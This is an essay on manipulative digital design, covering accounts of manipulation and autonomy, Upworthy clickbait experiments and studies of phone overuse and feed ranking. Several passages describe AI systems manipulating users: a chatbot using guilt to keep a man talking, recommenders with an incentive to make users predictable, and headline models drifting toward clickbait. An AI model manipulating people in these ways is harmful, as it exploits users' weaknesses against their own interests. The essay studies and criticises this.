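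The guilt trip and the martini therefore suggest that manipulation doesn't have to be secret. Secrecy often makes influence worse, since people can't guard against what they don't know about, but knowledge protects only those who can act on it. Experiments can measure how much it protects them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, measures how far users' beliefs shift in order to evaluate an interface that discloses a chatbot's manipulative tactics to them.

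With many features, the general method is open but the details are hidden. The woman with the holiday photographs may know that her app chooses its timing, but not that it chose this moment because she seemed unhappy.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

If the streaming company in the earlier example knew that its five-second countdown was too quick for tired older viewers, the retired teacher has a complaint under most of the accounts. But if the company kept the countdown because it produced the most viewing, perhaps nobody knew. Susser and colleagues require the secrecy to be intentional, so in that case, on their account, nobody manipulated her.

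There is good reason to think that manipulation requires some kind of intention. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines Alice, who feels insecure after spending the evening looking at her friends' party photographs. Her friend Brandon, who knows nothing about this, invites her to a concert. She may accept only because she feels insecure, but Brandon hasn't manipulated her.

It is much harder to say whose intention matters when the influence comes from a feed. Graff considers three candidates. The first is the company, but philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions of their own, and companies' public statements are too carefully managed to reveal much. The second is an individual employee, but sometimes nobody at a company foresees what its product will do. The third, the algorithm, is the most controversial.

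One solution is to ask why the influence occurs. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's edited collection, propose that something manipulates a person only if its tendency to influence people in that way helps to explain why it occurs. Brandon would have sent his message whatever mood Alice was in. But a ranking system might have learned to show a concert advertisement after party photographs because people like Alice buy tickets when they see them in that order. Similarly, bee orchids look like female bees because males deceived by the resemblance spread their pollen, even though orchids have no intentions.

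The teacher's countdown passes this test too, if its effect on tired people is why it won. Graff objects that nobody can fully explain what a large neural network does, but that is less of a problem here because the company's own records would show that the countdown won on viewing time. To find out whether it won because tired people didn't press the button in time, the company could compare results by age and time of day, or give a random group ten seconds instead of five. But passing the test is only a necessary condition for manipulation. An honest trailer may also exist because it excites people, so one of the five accounts is still needed to identify which effects are objectionable.

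*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Carroll and colleagues, breaks the question into four criteria.

- *Incentive.* A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward that the system receives in training. A recommender system, for example, may have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable people are easier to engage.
- *Intent.* This doesn't require a human-like mind. As Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, explain the idea, it is enough that people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
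- *Covertness.* The person doesn't know about the influence or doesn't understand it.
- *Harm.* The influence leaves the person worse off.

Incentive, intent, covertness and harm don't always occur together. A chatbot has an incentive to make the man feel guilty if its training rewarded longer conversations. But Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may have an incentive without acting on it, and a system may also produce a guilt-inducing sentence by chance. Researchers looking for intent could check whether the chatbot stops using guilt when guilt no longer keeps people talking. If the man understands what the chatbot is doing, its behaviour isn't covert, and if he laughs and goes to bed, it hasn't harmed him. Franklin and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on covertness, which they consider a good but fallible sign of manipulation. Experiments are needed to find out what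 trained systems do.

The company that runs a system can be at fault even if the system has no intentions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to attribute intention to an AI system, such as looking at its designers' aims or the product's purpose. It also suggests dropping intention and asking what harm was foreseeable, as negligence law does. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly thinks that a person can manipulate by trying to get his way and being reckless about how he does it.

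This seems the right way to treat the countdown. A company that tests thousands of changes and keeps whatever holds people longest can foresee that some of the changes it keeps will exploit a weakness, even if it can't tell which. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt, in the same collection as Pepp and colleagues, describe manipulation by engagement maximisation as emergent, more like collective action than one person's scheme. The teacher may therefore have a complaint against the company but not against any individual employee.

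Benn and Lazar (2022), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, think critics should worry less about such encounters. They consider the objections that AI-driven influence invades privacy, exploits people and manipulates them, and argue that each is stronger against a whole structure than against what one party does to another. They see the real problem as a crisis of legitimacy. A single notification may hardly affect anyone, for instance, but a few companies can steer what billions of people see although nobody gave them the authority. This concern is serious and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But it applies just as much to a feed that treats its users well, so it doesn't explain what is especially bad about the false badge.

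### Whether manipulation costs people their autonomy

Critics often assume that if a product manipulates people, it must also undermine their autonomy. *Autonomy and Online Manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) rejects this inference. It argues that manipulation undermines autonomy in many cases but not by definition, so critics need to check whether a particular manipulative product does so.

Klenk and Hancock give the example of Cordula, who uses an app that reminds her of her goals and prompts her to question whether she is only following convention. She eventually drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon, and she endorses every step. Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her although she is fully autonomous. It isn't obvious that the app has manipulated her, since she used it for exactly this purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a better example,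 in which a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend's tactics may reduce her autonomy a little that evening, but they help her to live as she has chosen. Whether she gains or loses overall depends on the facts, and Klenk and Hancock want critics to investigate such facts.

The facts may not support the common claim that users have little or no control over automated influence. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* disputes that claim with evidence about targeted advertising and attention, and locates the harm elsewhere.

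However, manipulation can wrong people without making them less autonomous. The philosopher Claudia Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one. Someone can object to being treated this way even if it did her no harm. Klenk and Hancock's objection therefore counts against the claim that manipulative products harm people's autonomy, but not the claim that they wrong people.

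Graff prefers to judge online influence by the risk it poses rather than by whether it counts as manipulation. On this "autonomy risk view", influence is wrong if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. Autonomy here requires that people can act for good reasons and that their decisions fit reasonably well with their own longer-term plans.

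The second part explains how a feed could do damage without misleading anyone. Alice means to spend her evenings learning French. A concert is a good way to spend one of them, and missing one lesson hardly matters. But if the feed detects when she feels insecure and offers her something more sociable each time, she may have a good reason for every evening out and still never learn French.

Graff compares the feed to asbestos. A landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos has wronged them, whatever the landlord intended and even if none of them can prove that it caused their cancer. On this view, critics can also argue that companies ought to change infinite scroll if it predictably keeps many people from their own plans, without deciding whether to call it manipulation.

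But the comparison depends on the word "predictably". Landlords can predict the danger of asbestos because researchers compared people who had breathed it with people who hadn't. Graff gives examples to illustrate the argument and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work. So Klenk and Hancock's demand for evidence still applies, although it is now easier to meet. It would be enough to show that people with feeds like Alice's abandon their plans more often than similar people without them, even if nobody could show that her own feed stopped her from learning French.

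The view also needs a threshold, because a gripping television drama can keep someone from learning French too. Graff accepts that autonomy is a matter of degree and objects only to influence that is likely to leave people *substantially* less autonomous than they would otherwise be. Deciding how large a reduction counts as substantial takes judgement and can't be settled by experiment.

### What would settle a disputed case

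People who disagree about whether infinite scroll is manipulative may simply have different beliefs about what it does. A company could test several of these beliefs on its own users.

A study could test whether the influence is hidden by asking people why they stayed and then explaining the feature to a random half of them. If those people aren't surprised and go on scrolling as before, the feature doesn't depend on secrecy to work. A study could also test whether people are acting against their better judgement by asking them at the start how long they want to stay, then giving some an endless feed and others a feed with pages. If the endless feed mostly adds time that people had planned to spend elsewhere, it counts as manipulation under the wider form of the trickery account. If it mostly saves them the trouble of tapping, it is closer to a convenience than a trap.

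Carelessness is harder to establish from outside, because it concerns what the company would have done in other circumstances. Klenk suggests asking whether designers chose a notification to show users a reason to open the app or to raise engagement no matter what. Internal documents sometimes show the motive, as when Facebook's showed that it had weakened its demotion of posts "bad for the world" to keep people opening the app. If a company drops a popular feature after learning that users regret the time it takes, that is good evidence that the company isn't careless.

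The two people might agree about all these facts and still disagree about whether "manipulation" is the right word. Anne Barnhill advises finding the feature of the influence that prompted the charge of manipulation, then asking whether influence of that sort is a problem and why. Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is not a separate wrong and is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Her account works well for the false badge, since users can reasonably claim a right that the company not lie to them. The retired teacher would find it harder to name a right, because nobody lied to her and she enjoyed the episode. She would have to claim something like a right to a fair chance to say no.

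She could also write to the company and explain that she can't reach the button in time. If the company confirms this but keeps the five-second countdown because it raises viewing, it can no longer claim that it didn't know about the problem.

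## Whether clickbait harms readers

The headline that withholds the name of the town with Britain's cheapest houses is barely manipulative on most accounts, but it may still waste readers' time. Evidence on such headlines is plentiful because publishers test them constantly and one publisher has released its results.

### Three things people call clickbait

Wasike (2026), a communication researcher, jokingly titled a paper *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* The title uses three tricks that people call "clickbait": it opens with an emotional word, leaves out who the professor is, and promises secrets that the paper doesn't contain.

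A false promise is a headline or picture that the content doesn't live up to. Wasike cites "The Tragic Real-Life Story of Tom Hanks", the headline of a rambling piece about the actor's less successful projects and his family's troubles when he was small. *Separating Clicks from Baits* (2026) found YouTube thumbnails that merged human and animal features, and others that announced a divorce the video did not substantiate.

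Headlines that withhold information are different, because the article may contain exactly what the headline offers. One headline in Wasike's paper began "He loves Beatles, menthol cigs", and readers who clicked learned that "he" was Kim Jong-Un.

Emotional wording means words such as "awful" or "heartbreaking", which can appear in a headline that is accurate and leaves nothing out.

Some people also use "clickbait" to mean any headline that gets clicks. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) distinguishes this sense from clickbait as a style, since a *New York Times* headline might attract many readers without using that style. The broad sense does not help determine what harms readers, because it covers every successful headline.

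### Why a missing name makes people click

Headlines that withhold information rely on curiosity, which the economist George Loewenstein (1994) explains in *The psychology of curiosity* as a response to a gap in knowledge. Someone notices the gap, feels deprived, and looks for the information that will end the feeling. A reader who has never wondered where houses are cheapest doesn't feel deprived until a headline makes her notice that she doesn't know. Loewenstein also describes curiosity as intense, short-lived, linked to impulsiveness and liable to disappoint when satisfied. A click may therefore show only that the reader wanted to end a feeling the headline caused.

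Curiosity can also be pleasant. Noordewier (2020) describes it as a mixture of wanting to end uncertainty and wanting to discover something, and how it feels depends on which desire is stronger. People buy detective novels, for example, knowing they will have to wait until the end for the solution.

*Urges now, interests later* (Dan, Leshkowitz and colleagues, 2025) separates a "hot" urge to know, which rises and fades quickly, from a cooler and more stable interest. In the experiments, 702 people chose between answers to questions that provoked a strong urge and answers to questions that interested them more. They tended to choose the first kind when they would get the answer straight away. A feed offers answers straight away, so publishers competing for clicks have a reason to provoke the urge.

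### What the Upworthy tests found

Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012, became famous for this style. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then randomly showed each visitor one of the four or five most promising versions and counted the clicks. Editors usually published the winner. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) covers 32,487 of these experiments, run from 2013 to 2015, in which the site displayed test headlines about 538 million times.

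Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the archive to study emotional wording. They analysed the 12,448 tests that compared different headlines. Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1 per cent. The average click rate was 1.39 per cent, so one more negative word added roughly three clicks for every 10,000 people who saw the headline. Sad words raised the click rate, fearful words lowered it, and angry words made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that anger may matter more for what people share in public than for what they read in private.

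The choice of headline affected clicks much more than a single negative word did. In a test of four headlines for a story about cannabis, the best drew clicks from 0.94 per cent of viewers and the worst from 0.58 per cent. Random assignment can show that one headline drew more clicks than another, but headlines in the same test differ in many ways, so estimating the effect of a particular word requires a statistical model. Matias (2024) reports that about 22 per cent of the tests in the archive were probably not properly randomised, most likely because a web cache served one version at a time. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

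The evidence on whether withholding information wins clicks was less clear. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine earlier comparisons between headlines that tease and headlines that summarise. Teasing did significantly better in two and significantly worse in three, and there was no clear difference in the other four.

Researchers suspected that whether a vaguer headline attracts more clicks depends on how much it already gives away. They analysed 8,977 Upworthy tests, scoring headlines for concreteness from 0 to 5 using ratings in which "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62. When all the headlines in a test were very vague, a more concrete one had a higher predicted click rate (0.91 per cent against 0.86). When all were very concrete, a vaguer one had the higher rate (1.17 per cent against 1.06). Both results fit the theory that people are most curious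 when they know something about the answer but not too much.

Upworthy would have gained clicks by making its headlines vaguer in 50.9 per cent of the tests, and by making them more concrete in only 8.7 per cent. Even at a site notorious for vague headlines, an editor seeking more clicks would usually have told readers less. Upworthy's readers may have been unusually drawn to vague headlines, so the proportions could differ at other sites.

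### What clickbait does to trust and understanding

Upworthy recorded who clicked, but not whether they were glad they did. Robertson and colleagues say they make no claim about how readers felt.

Wasike reviewed smaller experiments that questioned readers directly. According to the review, readers find headlines phrased as questions less trustworthy and less serious, and understand the article less well. They also find a story less credible when its headline withholds information. However, the effects can be tiny. *Diving Deep into Clickbaits* (2017) describes an experiment in which 2,057 American adults reacted more negatively to political headlines written as clickbait. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias put the effect of that experiment's question headlines at 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and found no clear effect for headlines that withheld information.

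A small loss of trust could still spread to publishers who don't use clickbait. In a study of 858 American social media users, Wasike trained some of them to spot clickbait. They became less inclined to click on, read or share it, and better at recognising clickbait headlines, but no better at telling clickbait from ordinary headlines when shown both. These results would be expected if the training had made them suspicious of headlines in general.

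False promises can also mislead people who never click, because they won't see any correction in the story. Wasike cites research finding that, in 75 per cent of cases, people who share news links on social media haven't opened the story.

### Headlines written by AI

A language model can write thousands of headlines in the time an editor takes to write 25, and a company can train it on records of which headlines won. In *Improving GenAI Content by Teaching AI the Why*, Sudhir (2026) warns that training on such results alone often makes models drift towards clickbait, as happened with the Upworthy data. Sudhir proposes also teaching the model why a headline worked. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes another remedy that uses two scoring models, one to reward engaging wording and one to penalise excess.

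The Chinese video company Kuaishou has tried something similar on a very large scale. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes several notifications for a video in different styles, including suspense, and sends the one that a second model predicts will get the most clicks. In a live test, the click rate was 14 per cent higher than for the notifications it replaced.

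Bie and colleagues also considered training the writing model directly on predicted clicks, but decided against it for now. People are much more likely to click when a notification mentions a pop idol or a specific number, so a model trained this way may learn to mention them even when they aren't in the video, without anyone intending it to mislead. As a further safeguard, the company removed past notifications from the training data if too many people had quickly abandoned the video or said they disliked it.

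### What one teasing headline might cost

Suppose a news site runs a story about the town with the cheapest houses and shows each of two headlines a million times. The click rates below are in the range Upworthy recorded, but the percentages of satisfied readers are invented.

| Headline | Click rate | Clicks | Glad they clicked | Sorry they clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the town | 1.4% | 14,000 | 9,800 (70%) | 4,200 |
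| Withholds the name | 1.8% | 18,000 | 9,000 (50%) | 9,000 |

In an A/B test, the teaser gets 29 per cent more clicks, but it satisfies 800 fewer readers and disappoints 4,800 more. If each disappointed reader loses a minute, the teaser wastes an extra 80 hours of readers' time.

The comparison is closer if readers like the article a little more. If 55 per cent of its readers were glad, the teaser would satisfy 9,900 people, slightly more than the plain headline, but it would still disappoint almost twice as many as the plain headline would. Somebody would then have to decide how many regretted minutes a satisfied reader is worth, which can't be worked out from the click rate.

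The table also leaves out the people who don't click. The plain headline gives all of them the answer. If only one in fifty cares about it, that is nearly 20,000 people, more than clicked on either version.

### Why platforms demote clickbait

Facebook announced its first measures against clickbait in 2014. It had surveyed users, and 80 per cent of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read an article before they clicked. It began to measure how long people stayed on an article, and treated a quick return to Facebook as a sign of disappointment. In 2016 its staff labelled tens of thousands of headlines according to whether they withheld information needed to understand what the article was about and whether they exaggerated in a way that created misleading expectations. Facebook used the labels to build a system that moved similar posts down the feed. Matias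 and colleagues note that the change made headline styles associated with Upworthy less visible.

Time spent reading is a good test for headlines that make false promises, because people leave when they see that the promised thing isn't there. But when a headline withholds a fact, such as the name of a town, a reader may spend four minutes hunting for it through nine padded paragraphs. Reading time is a poor test in that case, and a survey of readers would detect the padding.

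Facebook had a commercial reason to act against clickbait. The publisher earns money when a reader clicks, but a disappointed reader may lose interest in the whole feed, which can hurt Facebook's business. YouTube had a similar reason to stop ranking videos by click rate.

Even the author's gain from clickbait may not last. Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks over the years, and Robertson and colleagues think this may be because the style had lost its novelty. In March 2015 the site's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised for its outsized success and promised to change. Kuaishou's results also suggest that clicks are worth less to a company than they seem. The 14 per cent rise in clicks came with only a 0.067 per cent rise in daily users, although people open the app for many reasons besides notifications. Bie and colleagues note that poor notifications often lead people to turn notifications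 off or delete the app.

More recent measures target low-quality content in general. *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google wants a person to review titles written by AI. *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's article feed now also uses signals developed for its search engine to combat mass-produced AI content. Neither measure would stop a human editor from withholding a key detail from a headline, such as the name of a town.

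### Whether a few seconds matter

Editors can fairly say that headlines have always been meant both to summarise the story and to get people to read it. A headline that gives everything away is bad at getting people to read the story, and a newspaper can't inform people who don't read it. Each person also loses very little time. In the example, the extra 80 hours come to less than a third of a second for each person who saw the headline.

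Critics reply that small losses add up. If all the headlines Upworthy displayed in its tests had wasted time at that rate, the total would have been about 43,000 hours, or some 24 years of full-time work. But this total is a weak argument by itself, because no single person loses 24 years, and many would have spent the minute on something no better. One reader's total is more telling. Someone who regrets five one-minute clicks a day loses 30 hours a year, which she might well have preferred to spend on almost anything else.

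The other reply is that clickbait makes publishing worse. The race to the bottom that Tristan Harris describes among apps can happen among headlines too, and many publishers did copy Upworthy. If the novelty then wears off, publishers are left with vaguer headlines without having gained readers. This plausibly explains how headlines got worse. It is harder to say whether editors also began to choose worse stories, since Upworthy's experiments compared ways of presenting stories it had already chosen.

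### Which kinds are harmful

The case against clickbait is strongest when the headline makes a false promise. A site that announces an invented divorce wrongs the people it fools, even those who enjoy the video, because it got their clicks by deceiving them. It also harms many of them by wasting their time or leaving them with a false belief that they may pass on.

A headline that withholds the answer harms readers when the answer isn't worth the click. The harm is mostly to their reflective preferences, since they wouldn't have clicked had they known what the article said. Any one such headline has a negligible effect on well-being, and only a habit of clicking on them is likely to matter. A teaser doesn't wrong readers if the article gives the answer promptly, because they could see what they were being offered. Delaying the answer until the ninth paragraph to show them more advertisements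 is harder to justify.

Emotional wording hasn't been shown to harm readers. The Upworthy tests found that negative words attract slightly more clicks, but readers may still have been glad they clicked. "Five killed in hotel fire" is a sad headline because five people died. If nobody had died, the problem would be that the headline was false, rather than that its wording was emotional.

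## Whether users want the time they spend

Many people spend hours a day on their apps, so regretting that time matters more than regretting a single click. If they want to spend the time that way, a company that raises engagement is mostly giving them what they came for. Surveys are a weak test of whether they do, because people can complain about their phones without having to change how they use them. Economists have therefore run experiments in which people could act on their complaints, sometimes at a price.

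### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes an experiment on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, recruited in the spring of 2020 through advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Everyone installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. That time averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. When asked about their phone use in general, 42 per cent said they used their phones the right amount, and nearly all the rest said too much.

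The researchers define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem is a gap between how much people use something and how much they would have chosen in advance. People can have either without the other. A woman who practises the piano every day may be glad of the habit, and a man who eats too much cake at weddings may not eat it habitually.

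To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the six apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a fall of 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that, which suggests that the money was not the only thing keeping their use down. Participants predicted this lingering effect quite accurately. But they had known about the payments three weeks ahead and hardly cut down beforehand, although doing so would have made the money easier to earn.

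To measure self-control, the researchers let 60 per cent of participants, chosen at random, set a daily time limit for each app. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the phone closed the app. Some people could extend their time at once, others had to wait for up to 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Nobody was paid to use the limits, but 89 per cent set limits tight enough to affect them, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks.

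Participants also gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. Someone who is happy with how much she uses her phone has no reason to pay for limits on it, even if she uses it out of habit. A pianist who plays out of habit, for example, wouldn't want limits on her playing.

### How 16 per cent becomes 31 per cent

Allcott and colleagues are best known for estimating that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. Letting participants set time limits for themselves reduced their use by only 16 per cent, and the rest of the estimate comes from a model of habit formation.

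The first step in the model is to estimate temptation in dollars. Paying people $2.50 for each hour they cut reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar an hour. The limits reduced it by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, as much as a charge of $1.09 an hour would have done. By this estimate, people about to open an app act as if an hour on it were worth $1.09 more to them than they thought beforehand.

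The model then adds habit. From the speed at which the effect of the payments faded, the researchers estimated that an extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to an extra 0.34 minutes a day in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and so on. For someone whose use is steady, these effects add up to about 0.49 minutes now for each daily minute in the past. Without temptation, people would therefore use the apps for 24.3 minutes less. That would weaken their habit, which would reduce their use again, and so on:

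24.3 + (24.3 × 0.49) + (24.3 × 0.49²) + … = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day.

That is 31 per cent of 153 minutes. The experiment measured only about half of this effect directly, and one result counts against the other half. If the model is right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as old habits wore off, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

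The 16 per cent may be too low, because people often extended their limits. If they had kept to the limits they set, they would have spent 53 minutes a day less on their phones. It may also be too high, because the researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched the use they had just called ideal, and people who agree to install a tracking app may be unusual. About half the time people saved on the six apps went to other apps. The study also took place early in the pandemic, when most participants had more free time than usual.

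Participants vary widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

The brief also estimates that the overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $80 a year, which comes to some $20 billion a year for all American users. The cost per person is small because people place a similar value on their last hour on an app in advance and in the moment. By comparison, the brief cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of consumer surplus a year. People can therefore use an app much more than they want to and still be better off with it than without it.

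### Apps that many users would pay to abolish

People may also use an app they dislike because everyone else is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this among American college students in summer 2023. They first found out how much money each TikTok or Instagram user would want for deactivating the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it.

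They then described a possible study covering most of the student's university, and asked how much she would want to be paid to leave if the other participants had also received offers to leave. Finally, they asked her to choose between keeping all the participants' accounts active and deactivating them all, including her own. If she preferred to deactivate them, they found out how much money she would give up for it.

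| Active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if others also have offers to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would give up for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

It may seem contradictory to want $55 for leaving TikTok and yet be willing to pay $24 to abolish it. But suppose that a campus without TikTok is worth zero to a student. A campus where everyone uses it, including her, is worth −$24. If she alone leaves, she no longer gets the jokes or hears about the plans, and her position falls to −$79. Leaving alone would make her $55 worse off, so she stays. In general,

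benefit of using the app = value of the app's existence − value of being left out,

which in her case is 55 = −24 − (−79). A standard study of consumer surplus would record only the $55. The median of $31 that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for a month without Facebook may therefore partly reflect the cost of being left out.

When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted to live in a world without the app why they still used it, the most common reason was fear of missing out. But the typical user was less opposed to the apps than the averages suggest. The median TikTok user would pay $10 for a shutdown, while the median Instagram user would want $10 to accept one.

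If these students agreed to quit together, they might still be tempted to go back. Had they used the apps only because of their friends, they would have wanted little money to leave once their friends had gone, but they still wanted nearly $40. One reason may be that about 40 per cent of their mutual friends on Instagram weren't fellow students. Bursztyn and colleagues also suggest that some people would enjoy being among the few on campus who still had access.

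The study probably overstates how many students wish the apps did not exist. Only 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and 57 per cent of those said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Among the users who refused, the figure was lower but still substantial, at 39 per cent.

The other weakness is that the shutdown never happened. It required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up, and the panel from which the researchers recruited covered about 7 per cent of undergraduates at these colleges. The students didn't know this, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". The students put the chance of an Instagram shutdown at about 45 per cent, but each had only a tiny chance of being the one whose choice would count. She could therefore vote against TikTok with almost nothing at stake, much as people sign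 petitions for causes they wouldn't give money to.

Bursztyn and colleagues answer that students who thought the shutdown more likely were more in favour of it, and that students who answered the same questions about map apps placed a high value on keeping them. The map result shows that students weren't just confused by the questions or hostile to technology companies. It doesn't rule out that they wanted to express disapproval of TikTok in particular, since hardly anyone disapproves of map apps.

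Even if the figures are right, they have more to do with who uses an app than with how it holds attention. An app without infinite scroll could trap people in the same way, and so can an expensive school dance that half the guests wish nobody held. But the trap gives companies a reason to make being left out more unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from people without iPhones. A notification that someone's friends are all commenting on a video she hasn't seen could work similarly.

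### Whether people prefer what the ranking chooses

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed to test whether ranking by engagement gives people what they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. They mixed the posts together and asked the user about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

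Users rated the ranked posts only slightly higher than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings usually vary). But they rated the political posts that the ranking chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts among the newest, and the ones it chose were also much angrier.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Yet the ranking hardly improved their opinion of what they saw. Users still preferred the ranked posts overall, as defenders can fairly say, but the newest posts are a weak comparison because they include whatever the people a user follows have recently written.

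Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the ten posts they had said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, largely because it contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side, but attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of those without such attacks, they greatly reduced the attacks without showing people more of their own side. However, each feed drew on only about twenty posts, and a platform would have far more to choose from.

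These ratings show what people thought of a post just after reading it, but not what a feed does to them over months. During the 2020 American election campaign, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Milli and colleagues report that the change had no significant effect on users' hostility towards their political opponents, measured up to three months later. The trial couldn't show what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed, because people might then write different posts.

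Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, list the switch to chronological feeds among changes that reduced use and engagement by roughly 20 to 50 per cent. People may have used the apps less because the new feed was worse or because they found it easier to stop when they wanted to, and the time they spent can't show which.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

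Luo and colleagues studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the company asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random 10 per cent of users, the recommender system slightly boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m., until one had appeared in the user's feed.

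The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, people in the boosted group used the app 14.75 per cent more in the small hours and 2.18 per cent more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. Only 18 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender system had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched, so it had little data on how they would respond to more. In their view, the campaign's reminders supplied that data, and the system used it to adjust those people's feeds. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games videos in the boosted group's recommendations was 3.9 per cent higher than in the other group's, while the share of videos about books was 2.4 per cent lower.

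Because the company chose the users at random, the campaign almost certainly caused the increase, but the explanation is less certain. The share of celebrity entertainment was only 0.6 per cent higher over those eight weeks, though Luo and colleagues found that the largest increases tended to be in categories that celebrity fans also watched. Their estimates also imply that people who received a reminder because of the boost nearly doubled their late-night use that week, which is a large effect to attribute to one clip of under thirty seconds.

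Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match between users and videos. They may be right, but the evidence is that people watched more at two in the morning, when the company had been trying to get them to go to bed. In the two-system model, that increase could mean the feed became more valuable to users or only more moreish.

The result also matters for regulators who want apps to remind people to take breaks. The ranking system learns from reminders that appear as videos in the feed, so their effect may change over time. Regulators should check app use several weeks later, or require a plain message outside the feed.

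### Whether people mean it when they say they regret their use

Defenders can reply that people know they are supposed to say they spend too long on their phones, just as they are supposed to want to read more. A woman who has never minded her evenings on Instagram may express regret when a researcher asks about them.

The reply is strong against surveys and fairly strong against the students' votes to abolish TikTok. It is weaker against the time limits, because people had to live with those for 12 weeks. Some participants may have kept their limits to be consistent with what they had told the researchers. But those who had said they wanted to cut down tended to set tighter limits and give up more money to keep them, as one would expect if they meant it.

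Defenders can also point out that anyone who wants a time limit can already have one. Apple and Google build them into their phones for nothing, but few people use them. When Allcott and colleagues were recruiting, only 5 per cent of people said they already used an app to limit their phone use. (The researchers left those people out of the experiment.)

One explanation is that the free limits don't work well. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues say that the limits are buried in settings menus and that most let people override them immediately. Such limits are little help to someone who has trouble stopping. But a limit that can't be overridden might lock a woman out of her browser when her train has just been cancelled. If she had to wait two minutes before extending it, she could still look up the next train, while someone who was only bored might lose interest. The experiment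 randomly assigned people different delays, and the researchers are analysing how well each one worked.

Another explanation is that most people don't much mind their overuse. Someone whose overuse costs them $80 a year may reasonably decide that it isn't worth learning how to set a limit. This is probably the defenders' best reading of the evidence. But it doesn't fit everyone, since self-control problems added more than 100 minutes a day to some participants' use. It also depends on people knowing how much they overuse their phones. In the experiment, participants without payments or limits underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them their recent figures and offered a reward for accuracy.

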